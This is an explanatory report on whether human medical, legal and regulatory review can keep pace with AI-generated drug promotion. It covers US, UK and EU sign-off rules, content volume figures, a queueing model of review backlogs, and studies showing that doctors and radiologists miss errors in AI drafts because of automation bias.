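# Can human sign-off keep pace with machine-generated content in regulated medical communication?

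## What medical, legal and regulatory review does and what a signature certifies

In medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review, a drug company's own medical, legal and regulatory staff check material about a medicine before the company releases it. Companies call each item they review an asset, whether it is an email, web page, video or leaflet. The reviewers identify claims, which are statements about the medicine that need support, and compare them with the published evidence and the approved label, the product information that a regulator has authorised. Once the reviewers agree, a named and qualified person gives the sign-off, which means approving the item on the record and being accountable for it afterwards.

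The review process developed around human writers, who work slowly. A language model can draft an email for cardiologists, and thirty variants for thirty kinds of cardiologist, in a morning. Reviewers' reading has not sped up in the same way, so the industry has to ask whether the people who sign can keep pace with what they sign for. The answer depends on what the signature certifies, which differs between the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

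### One email, from draft to release

Suppose a company sells a tablet that lowers the risk of stroke, and the results of its trial have just come out. The brand manager, the marketer in charge of the tablet, wants to email British and American cardiologists about the results. Whether she writes the draft herself or gets it from an agency or a language model, she submits it for review under her own name.

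Along with the email, she submits its references and an annotation for each claim that links to the sentence or table supporting it. Companies rarely publish their internal review files, but the packages they send to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for advice give a fair idea of what those files contain. RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory staff, lists the contents of these packages: an annotated version, a clean version, the current label and a complete set of annotated references. The FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) polices this material. According to the FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, OPDP staff check whether the main materials for a product launch identify the source of support for each claim before they begin the full review.

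The company's medical, legal and regulatory reviewers often read the draft at the same time. Their job descriptions vary and overlap slightly. The medical reviewer, commonly a doctor or pharmacist, checks that the numbers match the trial paper, that the headline result is the one the trial set out to measure, and that the patients in the trial resemble those described in the email. The lawyer looks for legal risks, such as a comparison that a rival might sue over, a chart that a journal may own, or an offer at the foot of the page that might look like an inducement to prescribe. The regulatory reviewer checks that the disease, dose and patients match the approved label and that the safety information is present and easy to see. This reviewer usually also knows which authority needs a copy and when.

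The reviewers' comments go back to the brand manager through the review system, attached to the words they concern. Some comments will conflict. For example, the medical reviewer may want a qualification in the headline, while the regulatory reviewer would prefer it as a separate sentence. A coordinator or a short meeting settles the disagreement. The brand manager then revises the piece, answers each comment and resubmits. Second rounds tend to concentrate on the changes, which saves time but can miss new problems, because a small edit to one sentence can alter how a reader understands the next. When no objections remain open, the company locks the version. A signatory must then certify the British mailing, and the company prepares an FDA filing for the American one.

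### Promotion and everything else

How strict the approval must be depends on the type of communication. The UK standard is the Code of Practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the industry's trade body. Virtually every drug company operating there accepts the Code, and the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) administers it independently of the ABPI. The stroke email is clearly promotion under the ABPI (2024) edition, which defines promotion broadly as any activity by a company, or with its authority, that promotes the prescription, supply, sale or use of its medicines.

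Suppose a cardiologist writes to the company, unprompted, to ask whether the tablet is suitable for patients with kidney disease. The company's reply does not count as promotion, provided it deals only with her question, is accurate, does not mislead and is not promotional in nature. The company may draft standard replies in advance for common questions. But the exemption covers only unsolicited enquiries. If the stroke email had ended with "write to us for more data", the company would have solicited the enquiry and the exemption would not apply.

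Under the Code, a signatory or another "appropriately qualified person" should examine a reply of this kind, but nobody has to certify it. The same applies to press releases. Educational material for patients about a disease does need a certificate, even when the company does not intend it to promote anything. A patient leaflet that falls outside the definition of promotion becomes promotional once a company uses it to sell.

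### The standards reviewers apply

The first test is consistency with the approved label. If the label covers stroke prevention in adults with an irregular heartbeat, the email must not suggest the tablet for everyone with high blood pressure. The FDA allows for claims that are not in the label but may be consistent with it, and a company that asks for advice on such a claim can attach its own analysis of why the two agree. The British wording is similarly loose, requiring material to be "not inconsistent" with the marketing authorisation. Reviewers therefore have to use judgement and cannot rely on a search for matching phrases.

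The ABPI Code also requires a company to be able to substantiate any information, claim or comparison, and to provide the evidence on request. The Code records cases in which companies based claims on published papers with incorrect arithmetic or statistical methods, so it requires a statistical appraisal before statistical information goes into any material. A reviewer may therefore have to reject a claim even when it matches its reference exactly.

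Some words imply more than they seem to. The FDA treats "drug of choice" as a claim of superiority, which needs supporting evidence. The British Code bans unqualified use of the word "safe", including in phrases such as "proven safety". "New" is acceptable in the UK for twelve months after a product becomes generally available, but in the US, OPDP generally accepts it for only six months from first marketing. An email that calls a product "new" nine months after launch can therefore be acceptable in the UK but not in the US.

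Reviewers also check the balance between benefit and risk, which depends partly on typography. US regulations require side effects and contraindications to appear with a prominence and readability "reasonably comparable" to the claims of effectiveness, taking account of layout, contrast, headlines and white space. In an FDA illustration, the words "Benefits" and "Disadvantages" are the same type size but not comparably prominent, because colour and contrast make the first far easier to notice.

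The hardest standard is net impression, which is what an audience takes from the whole item. An item can mislead even if each sentence is accurate. The ABPI Code forbids material that misleads "either directly or by implication, by distortion, exaggeration or undue emphasis". The PMCPA (2025), in its guidance on promoting medicines before and outside their authorisation, likewise tells companies always to consider the "overall impression".

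Here is a sentence for the stroke email:

> In a two-year trial, patients who took the tablet had half as many strokes as patients who took a placebo.

Assume the trial found 10 strokes per 1,000 patients on placebo and 5 per 1,000 on the tablet. The sentence above is true, because the relative risk fell by 50%. The absolute risk fell from 1% to 0.5%, so doctors would need to treat 200 patients for two years to prevent one stroke. Assume also that serious bleeding rose from 8 to 14 per 1,000. For every 1,000 patients treated, the tablet then prevented five strokes and caused six serious bleeds. A cardiologist who reads only the sentence above will get the wrong impression of the tablet's benefits and risks.

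The British Code expressly addresses the first half of this problem by saying that companies should never give a relative risk without the absolute risk. Putting the absolute risk in a footnote would not be a safe fix, because claims have to stand on their own and the Code generally disapproves of qualifying them in footnotes. The bleeding is a question of balance across the whole email. Errors of this type are difficult for any reviewer, human or automated, because the sentence agrees with its source, and the reviewer has to know the rest of the trial to see what the writer left out.

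### The United States: file on first use

American law requires few checks between a drug company's own review of its promotional material and the material's release to the public. The central rule is a single paragraph in the eCFR's *§ 314.81 Other postmarketing reports*. The company that holds the approval for a drug "shall submit specimens of mailing pieces and any other labeling or advertising" it has devised to promote the drug. Labeling is due "at the time of initial dissemination of the labeling" and advertisements "at the time of initial publication". Each submission must include a completed Form FDA 2253 and a copy of the current professional label.

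The FDA receives the stroke email at the same time as the cardiologists. It says it requires pre-approval of advertisements only "in rare instances", for example as part of a compliance action against a company. If it objects to an email, it usually does so after doctors have read it.

A stricter timetable applies to drugs given accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant for a serious disease on early evidence. Unless the agency agrees otherwise, companies must submit promotional material meant for the first 120 days after approval while the FDA is still reviewing the drug, and later material at least 30 days before its first use, according to the FDA's *Advertising & Promotional Labeling Questions and Answers*. Even then, they do not have to wait for the FDA to approve the material before using it.

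Any company may also ask OPDP for comments on a draft. For core launch materials, the office aims to respond within 45 calendar days after a screening period of five business days, not counting time spent consulting other experts in the agency. Other launch materials have lower priority. Few marketers would submit a routine email on that timeline, and submitting thirty variants of one would be unworkable.

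The filing rule requires companies to submit specimens, a form and a label, but it does not require a doctor, a lawyer or anyone else to read the material first. American companies run MLR review because they are liable for what they publish, and they decide who reviews, for how long and who signs. What an American sign-off certifies therefore depends on the company's own procedure.

### The United Kingdom: a named person certifies the final form

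British practice is far more specific. Under Clause 8.1 of the ABPI Code, a company must not issue promotional material until one person has certified its final form, "to which no subsequent amendments will be made". That person must be a registered medical practitioner, a UK-registered pharmacist or, for purely dental products, a dentist, and must not have developed the material. The company must give the names and qualifications of its signatories in advance to the PMCPA and the UK medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. It should consider product knowledge, experience, length of service and seniority when choosing them.

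The Code also requires the signatory for promotional material to certify that they have examined its final form and believe that it meets the advertising regulations and the Code, is not inconsistent with the marketing authorisation and the summary of product characteristics (the British counterpart of the American label), and is "a fair and truthful presentation of the facts about the medicine". Material still in use needs a new certificate at least every two years, and the company must keep each certificate for at least three years after the material's last use.

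This statement firmly ties one exact version of one item to a professional who could lose their registration. Its weakness is that it certifies the person's belief after an examination, and the Code does not define how thorough that examination must be. The certificate need not record how many references the signatory opened or how long they spent reading.

The notes to Clause 8.1 of the Code describe the final form of dynamic content, such as a website whose pages change with the visitor, as "not static". The company must consider the context in which each piece appears, but it does not have to certify every possible combination. A company could certify twenty paragraphs and let software assemble them into hundreds of emails. The notes are much harder to apply to text that a language model writes afresh for each reader, because there is no fixed piece to certify. The Code does not address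 that case. The PMCPA plans to do the main work on updating the Code in 2027.

In an answer on the use of AI in review, last revised in June 2025, the PMCPA (2025) says that companies may use AI to support compliance, but that its use "does not absolve a company of any of its responsibilities under the Code". Requirements such as certification under Clause 8.1 "cannot be fulfilled solely by the use of AI". If a complaint involves AI, the panel that hears it may consider the company's processes and governance.

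The word "solely" means that a program cannot be the signatory. The PMCPA does not say how much of the work a program may do before the signatory reviews it, or how much of the program's output she may accept without checking. On the face of it, a pharmacist who reads every reference and one who glances at a row of green ticks have both avoided relying solely on AI.

### The European Union: review as an exemption from labelling

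The second paragraph of Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to disclose that text is artificially generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply when the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply, includes the full legal text.

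The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. A late amendment to the Act gave some developers until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to build machine-readable marks into the output of systems already on the market, but it did not extend the deadline for deployers. Text that a company generated before August and published afterwards also needs a label, unless the exemption covers it.

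In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) includes public health among the matters of public interest that fall under the duty, and one of its examples is an AI-edited article comparing the effects of diets on a disease. The duty therefore covers an AI-written web page about stroke for the general public, but not a reply to one doctor's question, because private professional correspondence does not count as published.

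It is less clear whether the duty covers promotional material. The guidelines place advertising text outside it, but their example excludes advertisements with health claims, which medicine advertisements usually make. That does not mean that every medicine advertisement counts as text that informs the public. It is also unclear whether the stroke email counts as published. Text is published when an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated readers can reach it, which rules out a closed private group. A mailing list of several thousand cardiologists falls between the two, and the guidelines give no similar example. A cautious company will arrange its review to meet the conditions of the exemption in case the duty applies.

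The European Commission is stricter than the PMCPA about what that review must contain. It requires a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. The alternative to review is editorial control, which requires the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not qualify, and neither does having a second AI system review and edit the articles while a human editor only corrects the grammar. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off, so a company would lose it by letting a model shorten the subject line and rephrase the opening of a certified email.

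A normal MLR review should easily pass this test, since the guidelines mention "professional validation chains" as an example of human review. As evidence, companies outside the media that sign the voluntary code need only provide the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff allocated to adequate review. They do not have to document the review of any individual text.

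The consequences of skipping the review also differ. Under Article 50(4), a company may publish unreviewed AI text if it labels it, though other laws on medicines advertising still apply. In Britain, the company may not issue uncertified promotional material. The European exemption for reviewed content covers only text, so a realistic AI-generated video of a fictional doctor that viewers would take for authentic needs a label even after human review.

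### When a review is meaningful

These rules establish that a person signed, and some establish who. Judging whether the signature protects anyone requires a further standard. In this report, a review is meaningful if the reviewer has time to check the claims against their sources, finds a known share of the errors, and can stop the release. No regulator has adopted this whole definition, though each of the rules above includes part of it.

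The rules protect the authority to stop release better than any other condition. Clause 8.1 makes release depend on the certificate, which gives the signatory a veto that the author cannot hold. The European Commission requires the power to reject when a company relies on editorial control. A company can still undermine this formal power in practice, for instance by sending each refused item to a more lenient signatory.

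Review time gets much less attention. If the stroke email contains twelve claims and each takes five minutes to trace to its source, checking it takes an hour. A reviewer with sixty such emails in a day cannot check them all this way, whatever the certificates state. Neither the ABPI Code nor the American filing rule sets a minimum review time. The European Commission's code comes closest of these texts by calling for an overview of the staff allocated to "adequate" review, but it gives no figure for what is adequate.

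None of the British, American or European texts described here requires a company to test what share of real errors its reviewers find. A company can measure this share, called sensitivity, by putting a known number of errors into a batch of drafts, passing the batch through the normal process, and counting how many come back marked. Sensitivity need not be 100%, which no human reviewer reaches, but someone has to know roughly what it is, because the certificate is the same whether the signatory finds nine errors in ten or three in ten.

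## How much material arrives and how much reviewers can read

The time a signatory can spend on each asset depends on how many assets arrive each week and how many people share the reading. Most published figures on both come from companies that sell software or services for MLR review and benefit when customers believe reviewers are overwhelmed. The FDA, which has nothing to sell, counts the promotional material that companies file with it, and those counts have grown much more slowly than the vendors' figures.

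### Industry figures on volume

The industry's most often repeated figures appear in *Building the Future of MLR with AI*, a white paper from Veeva, whose PromoMats software routes drug companies' material through review. Veeva reports that content production rose 29% in the United States and 7% worldwide from 2022 to 2023. It also counts more than 25,000 new pieces a week of one type of content, the presentations that sales representatives show to doctors. That would come to about 1.3 million pieces a year, although the white paper does not define a piece. Veeva also finds that field teams, the representatives and other staff who meet doctors, rarely or never use 77% of approved content.

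Veeva provides much less information about reviewers. It refers to "stagnant or reduced reviewer headcounts" but gives no number, period or survey. The claim may well be true, but readers cannot check it or use it to calculate a ratio of assets to reviewers.

Abhi Basu, who founded a platform for managing companies' approved wording, writes in pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR* (2026) that the number of materials entering review is growing faster than review capacity. He supports this with Veeva's 29% rise but gives no figure for review capacity. He also attributes the rise to the industry's "2025 benchmarks", although Veeva's figure describes 2023.

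### What the FDA counts

Each American filing includes a Form FDA 2253, so the agency can count filings regardless of which software companies buy. FDA's *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics* page charts both the forms and the individual materials, since one form can cover several pieces. OPDP also publishes yearly totals in its newsletter, *The Brief Summary*. The 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 issues each cover the previous year.

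| Year | Form 2253 submissions | Change reported by the FDA | Individual pieces | Change reported by the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 59,000 | +5% | over 145,000 | +7.5% |
| 2022 | over 64,000 | −5% | over 140,000 | −5.5% |
| 2023 | over 67,000 | +3.8% | over 139,000 | −0.4% |
| 2024 | over 70,000 | +5.0% | over 150,000 | +7.9% |

The FDA's submission counts are inconsistent. It described the 2022 total of 64,000 as a 5% fall, but that is about 8% more than the 59,000 it had given for 2021. The counts of individual pieces are consistent, allowing for rounding, and are closer to what a reviewer reads. Compounding their yearly changes gives a total rise of less than 2% from 2021 to 2024.

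In 2023, Veeva's measure of American content rose by 29% while the FDA's count of pieces fell slightly, but the two measures cover different things. The FDA counts only prescription drug promotion that companies finished and filed. Veeva's white paper does not define "content creation", which could include abandoned drafts, revised versions and non-promotional material. Veeva's total could also have risen because existing customers moved more of their work onto its software.

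The FDA count understates reviewers' workload because it leaves out drafts that never reach a doctor and repeat readings of the same email after each correction. But it is hard to believe that new American promotion grew by anything like 29% in a year when filings stayed flat. Anyone using that figure to plan a review team should first count the team's own submissions.

Sullivan, Aikin and colleagues (2016), in *Prescription Drug Promotion from 2001-2014*, analysed the forms that the FDA received over those fourteen years. Internet promotion, which includes emails, websites and social media, rose throughout the period, while other promotion rose and then fell. Pieces for healthcare professionals outside the internet rose from 25,378 in 2001 to 47,071 in 2007, then fell to 39,983 by 2014. Consumer pieces outside the internet rose from 6,870 in 2001 to 15,993 in 2009, then fell slightly to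 15,186 by 2014. The FDA researchers acknowledged that the agency might not be able to review every submission because of the volume.

Sullivan and colleagues point out that a count of filings does not show how many people saw each piece. The newsletters also do not separate AI-written material from the rest, and the newest total in the table is for 2024. Language models have become far more capable since then, so a flat trend up to 2024 is weak evidence about 2026.

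### How long approval takes

Estimates of approval time also come from vendors. According to Veeva, the global average is 21 days, and the steps before formal review add five to 150 days per asset. At an industry conference, William McCully, a co-founder of the review software company Aithena, put the average at about 15 days, half in review and half in "back and forth re-edits", according to a session summary that Reuters Events produced with generative AI. Neither company explains how it chose its sample, or exactly when it starts and stops counting the days.

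Hank Du, Aithena's other co-founder, attributed the delay to reviewers spending relatively little time in the review system itself. Much of their time goes on related work, such as reading references and agreeing messages with brand teams, while other assets wait for someone to pick them up. If Du is right, a pharmacist might need an hour for the stroke email and still return it a week later.

Veeva also reports that rising volume has not affected how long review takes, a claim that deserves more attention than its 21-day figure. The claim also appears in another version of the white paper, which omits that figure. Steady approval times could mean that reviewers are spending less time on each asset, even though an overloaded team might be expected to take longer, because Veeva also reports flat or falling numbers of reviewers. If a fixed number of reviewers with no spare time handled 7% more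 content worldwide, each asset got about 7% less of their time. In the United States, where Veeva reports a 29% rise, each would have got about 22% less.

Turnaround time may have stayed steady because reviewers had time to spare, or because marketers reused approved passages that needed little checking. But reviewers could also have read less carefully, and a company that tracks only days to approval would not notice the difference.

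### How one email becomes 180 assets

Companies used to limit the number of versions of an email because each one took up an agency's time. In *From automation to oversight*, Holah (2026) writes that companies now generate "multiple variants, formats, and derivatives from a single core asset", and argues that the difficulty has moved from producing content to reviewing it. Holah runs a review service at IQVIA, a health data and services company, so he also has a commercial interest. He gives no volumes, but it is easy to show how the versions multiply.

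Suppose the brand manager wants her stroke email adapted for six kinds of doctor, with a brief and a fuller version for each. She wants every version as an email, a web page and a set of slides, in five countries. That makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 180 assets. A sixth country would add 36, or a fourth format would add 60. With a language model, she can produce the extra drafts for almost no money or effort.

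Adapted versions of an approved email take reviewers more work. The approved label can differ between countries, so a claim that is acceptable in one may go beyond the label in another. A shortened version may drop the sentence that gave the absolute risk. On a slide, the bleeding figures may end up in small type below a large chart. Each of these changes can make the net impression misleading, even though every remaining sentence came from an approved email.

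Reviewers do not have to review every asset from scratch, though. If they read the core email in full and need a quarter as long for each of the other 179 assets, the whole set takes about as long as 46 full reviews. That saving depends on how the company makes the variants. A reviewer can concentrate on the change if software swaps one approved paragraph for another, but she can skip very little if a model rewrites every sentence for each audience, and the total then moves back towards 180 full reviews.

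Approved material can also need another review later. Suppose the regulator adds a bleeding warning to the tablet's label a year after launch. The company must then quickly find, revise and approve every affected asset still in use. A model can write the 180 corrections in an afternoon, so they all reach the review team at once.

### What happens when a review team fills up

The effect of extra volume on waiting time is easy to underestimate because it stays small for a long while and then becomes very large. A queueing model with hypothetical numbers shows why.

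Suppose a review team can handle 100 assets in a 40-hour week, which is an average of 24 minutes each. Treat the team as a single server, meaning that it deals with one asset at a time. Assume also that assets arrive at random and that review times vary randomly around their average (in technical terms, Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed review times). The average time an asset spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is then:

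mean time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Multiplying that time by the arrival rate gives the average number of assets in the system, including the one under review.

| Arrivals per week | Spare capacity per week | Mean time in the system | Mean number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.05 weeks (2 working hours) | 4 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.2 weeks (1 working day) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 week | 99 |

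Going from 80 to 99 arrivals a week adds less than a quarter to the workload but makes the wait twenty times as long, because random arrivals come in clusters. A team with room for 20 more assets a week soon clears the pile from a busy Monday, while a team with room for only one more is still working through it when the next cluster arrives.

With Veeva's 29% increase, the team that started with 80 assets a week receives 103 and can review 100. The formula no longer gives an average, because the backlog grows without limit. It grows slowly at first, reaching about 166 assets after a year. That is less than two weeks' work, so a manager could mistake it for a temporary busy spell, but it will not clear unless arrivals fall or capacity rises.

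Corrections can have the same effect without any growth in new material. If reviewers send back 20% of submissions each time, 80 new assets a week lead to 16 second reviews, about 3 third reviews and so on, for a total of 80 / 0.8 = 100 reviews. That is the team's entire weekly capacity, so the average wait again has no limit. If better drafting cut the share of returns to 10%, the same 80 assets would need only 89 reviews. McCully estimates that re-editing takes half the approval time, so reducing rework may be a sensible way to free capacity. A lower return rate is not always an improvement, however, because tired reviewers can also lower it by raising fewer objections.

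If a company triples its output to 240 assets a week with the same staff and insists that nothing wait, each asset can have at most 100/240, or about 42%, of its former reading time. The average falls from 24 minutes to 10. The hour needed to trace the twelve claims in the stroke email falls to 25 minutes, enough to trace five of them. Even these times are slightly generous, because a team working at full capacity has no slack when assets arrive in clusters. To keep a fifth of its capacity spare, as it did with 80 arrivals a week, the team would have to be able to review 300 assets a week, spending only eight minutes on each.

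In the model, a banner with one claim counts the same as a brochure with 150. The model assumes random arrivals, but real submissions cluster around launches and medical conferences. It also leaves out the separate queues for medical, legal and regulatory reviewers, the slowest of whom determines when an asset can move on. Nor does it include reviewers' other work or the week a brand manager may take to answer their comments. These omissions help to explain why vendors report approval times of two or three weeks while the model gives two hours at 80 arrivals. Queueing alone would produce a three-week wait only if the team had almost no spare capacity. Even a 1% rise in volume would then make the backlog grow without end, which does not fit Veeva's report of stable approval times.

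The model's most important assumption for sign-off is that a reviewer spends the same time on each asset whether four are waiting or 400, so extra volume only causes delay. But reviewers facing a launch date can read faster instead. A company might then never see the backlog that the model predicts, because its reviewers have kept up by checking less.

### Whether companies should produce less

If field teams rarely or never use 77% of approved content, companies could stop making much of it and give reviewers less to read. Kara Hansen, a product director at the drug company Genentech, makes a similar point in Veeva's *Pulse Field Trends Report* (2025): "Just because you can create more content doesn't always mean you should." The report, which draws on activity records from Veeva's own sales software, finds that field teams use content in fewer than half of their meetings. A typical meeting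 uses fewer than four slides, which leaves little room for more.

Identifying unused assets before review could greatly reduce the number submitted. If the 77% applied to every asset a company makes, the company would submit 55 assets a week at triple volume instead of 240, and the original team would have time to spare.

Companies probably couldn't identify the assets that would go unused that well, because use becomes visible only after approval, when the reviewers have already done the work. A company might avoid submitting a third of those assets, which would cut submissions by about 26%. The team with 103 arrivals a week would then go back to about 77, which it can handle. The team with 240 would still have 178, far beyond its capacity. Cutting unused assets at this rate can therefore offset the growth that Veeva reports for 2023, but not a tripling.

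The 77% covers only material for field teams, not web pages, patient leaflets or emails that a company sends centrally. Material that is rarely used can also still be useful. A representative may need an approved slide on kidney disease only twice a year, when a doctor asks about it. Personalisation makes such cases more common, because an email for one narrow group of cardiologists will have few recipients however well it works.

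Marketers have reasons to keep producing, too. Veeva reports that doctors start more than twice as many new patients on a treatment after meetings in which field staff share content. This may be partly because representatives are more likely to show content to doctors who are already interested, but brand managers will still find the number persuasive. Veeva also quotes John Postley of Boehringer Ingelheim, who wants field staff to use closer to 90% or 100% of the content. A company could get there by cutting the library or by pressing field staff to show more of it, but the second approach would not reduce the amount reviewers have to read.

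Another problem is that the brand manager benefits from a thirtieth variant, while the reviewers spend the time checking it. Agency fees for each draft used to limit how many she requested. Language models have mostly removed that limit, so a company that wants one would have to impose its own, for example by giving each brand a quarterly allowance of review hours.

The industry has cut a whole category of promotion before. Its 2008 guidelines prohibited non-educational gifts to healthcare professionals, and Sullivan and colleagues found that FDA submissions for such giveaways fell from 4,141 in 2007 to 86 in 2014. Giveaways are easy to recognise, so banning them was simpler than asking marketers to predict which emails will go unopened. But the drop shows that volume responds to rules that companies set for themselves.

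Retiring old material is easier than predicting which new material will be used, because the company has usage records for the old material. In the UK it would also save review time by reducing the number of two-yearly recertifications. If a company certifies 80 new assets a week and a quarter of them are still in use two years later, it faces 20 extra certifications a week. That would use up all the spare capacity of the team in the example.

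### Hiring and outsourcing

Hiring more reviewers works well for moderate growth. If the team with 103 arrivals a week hires just enough staff to raise its capacity from 100 to 110, the endless backlog disappears and the average time in the system drops to less than one working day. Larger teams also cope better with clusters of arrivals. In the same model, a team that doubles both its arrivals and its capacity, to 160 and 200, halves the time each asset spends in the system.

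How long a company has to prepare depends on which growth figure is right. If submissions rise by 7.9% a year, as the FDA's count of pieces did in 2024, a team that starts with 80 a week passes 100 in the third year, which leaves time to recruit and train. At Veeva's 29%, it passes 100 in the first year. If submissions tripled, the team would need three times the staff to keep its original reading time and slack, and a new writing tool could triple a company's drafts within weeks.

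Money may not be the main obstacle. McCully estimates that a drug company's average national subsidiary, or affiliate, spends about £1.5 million a year on review time, excluding outside reviewers and agency re-edits. He gives no method, and his company profits from making the figure look large. If it is roughly right, tripling the review staff would cost an average affiliate another £3 million a year. That is a lot for a small affiliate with few products, but a large one with a successful medicine could afford it.

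Experienced people are harder to get. British signatories need practice as well as a professional registration, and McCully, a former signatory, says that people gain their experience as reviewers first. A company cannot produce many more signatories in a quarter. It may end up with fewer if it gives the junior checking to software, because future signatories learn the job by doing that checking.

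Outsourcing helps most with the slow work of matching claims to evidence. Du says that companies often send this technical review to third parties, and that some of the materials in Aithena's pilots contained 100 or even 200 claims. At five minutes each, 200 claims would take nearly 17 hours to check. A contractor can do this before a senior reviewer opens the file, and can add staff for a launch. The drug company is still responsible for the result, so its own staff need time to check the contractor's work.

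Even if a company outsources earlier review, a British signatory still has to examine each promotional asset herself. At 240 assets a week and ten minutes each, that takes 40 hours, which fills her working week and leaves no time for meetings, difficult cases or the items she sends back. The company would need a second signatory to give each asset even ten minutes, and about six signatories to give each an hour.

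## Which errors reviewers catch and miss in machine-written text

A signatory who has ten minutes to review an email can read every word and still approve a mistake. Aithena has measured how many errors MLR reviewers find, but most research on people checking machine-written text concerns doctors. Many American doctors now use a language model to draft replies to patients' online messages, then correct and send the drafts. Like a signatory, the doctor is responsible for text she did not write.

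### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

The closest experiment to MLR review is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

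Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and 19 of the 20 sent at least one of the four without correcting its error.

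Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in place. A drug company therefore can't treat edits in its review system as proof that someone checked the claims.

The physicians' opinions were no better as evidence. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

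The experiment shows that a qualified person can read a short text on a familiar subject and approve it without noticing a dangerous error. But it was small, so its miss rates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 41% to 85%. The researchers also chose the four errors, and a different four might have been easier to spot. Every physician saw AI drafts, so the results don't show whether they would have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft.

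### Why qualified readers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information.

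The clearest measurement in the *Augmentation or erosion?* review comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Reviewers could come to trust a writing tool in the same way if it produces many clean emails before its first serious mistake.

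Extra volume creates conditions that make the bias worse. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that high workload and time pressure make it more likely. Difficulty in verifying the output has the same effect, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Reviewers can accept twelve claims much faster than they can trace them to twelve papers.

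Attention also declines over a long task. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step around a plain dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more after the first half hour. Reading differs because the text stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between the older experiments, which used brief signals, and radiology, where a radiologist can look at an X-ray until she chooses to move on. A tired reviewer can also reread a sentence, but she may not notice that she needs to.

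Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when it appeared in 1% of images. Professional training does not remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

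Reviewers may miss rare errors partly because their attention wanders after they check many items and find nothing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 members of the public to search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

The remaining cause is that the reader has to recognise what is absent, which may make omissions particularly hard to identify. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *For the record*, a review of research on software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes. The explanation is plausible, but it has less direct experimental support than the other three. Omissions were also more common than inventions in the AI notes they reviewed. Omissions affected 3.45% of transcript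 sentences, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were inventions. However, 44% of the inventions could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

The stroke email has an omission too: it gives the relative risk without the absolute risk or the extra bleeding.

### Training, experience and evidence

Companies often respond to automation bias by training staff to question AI. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether such training is enough. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the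 six recommendations.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT voluntarily.

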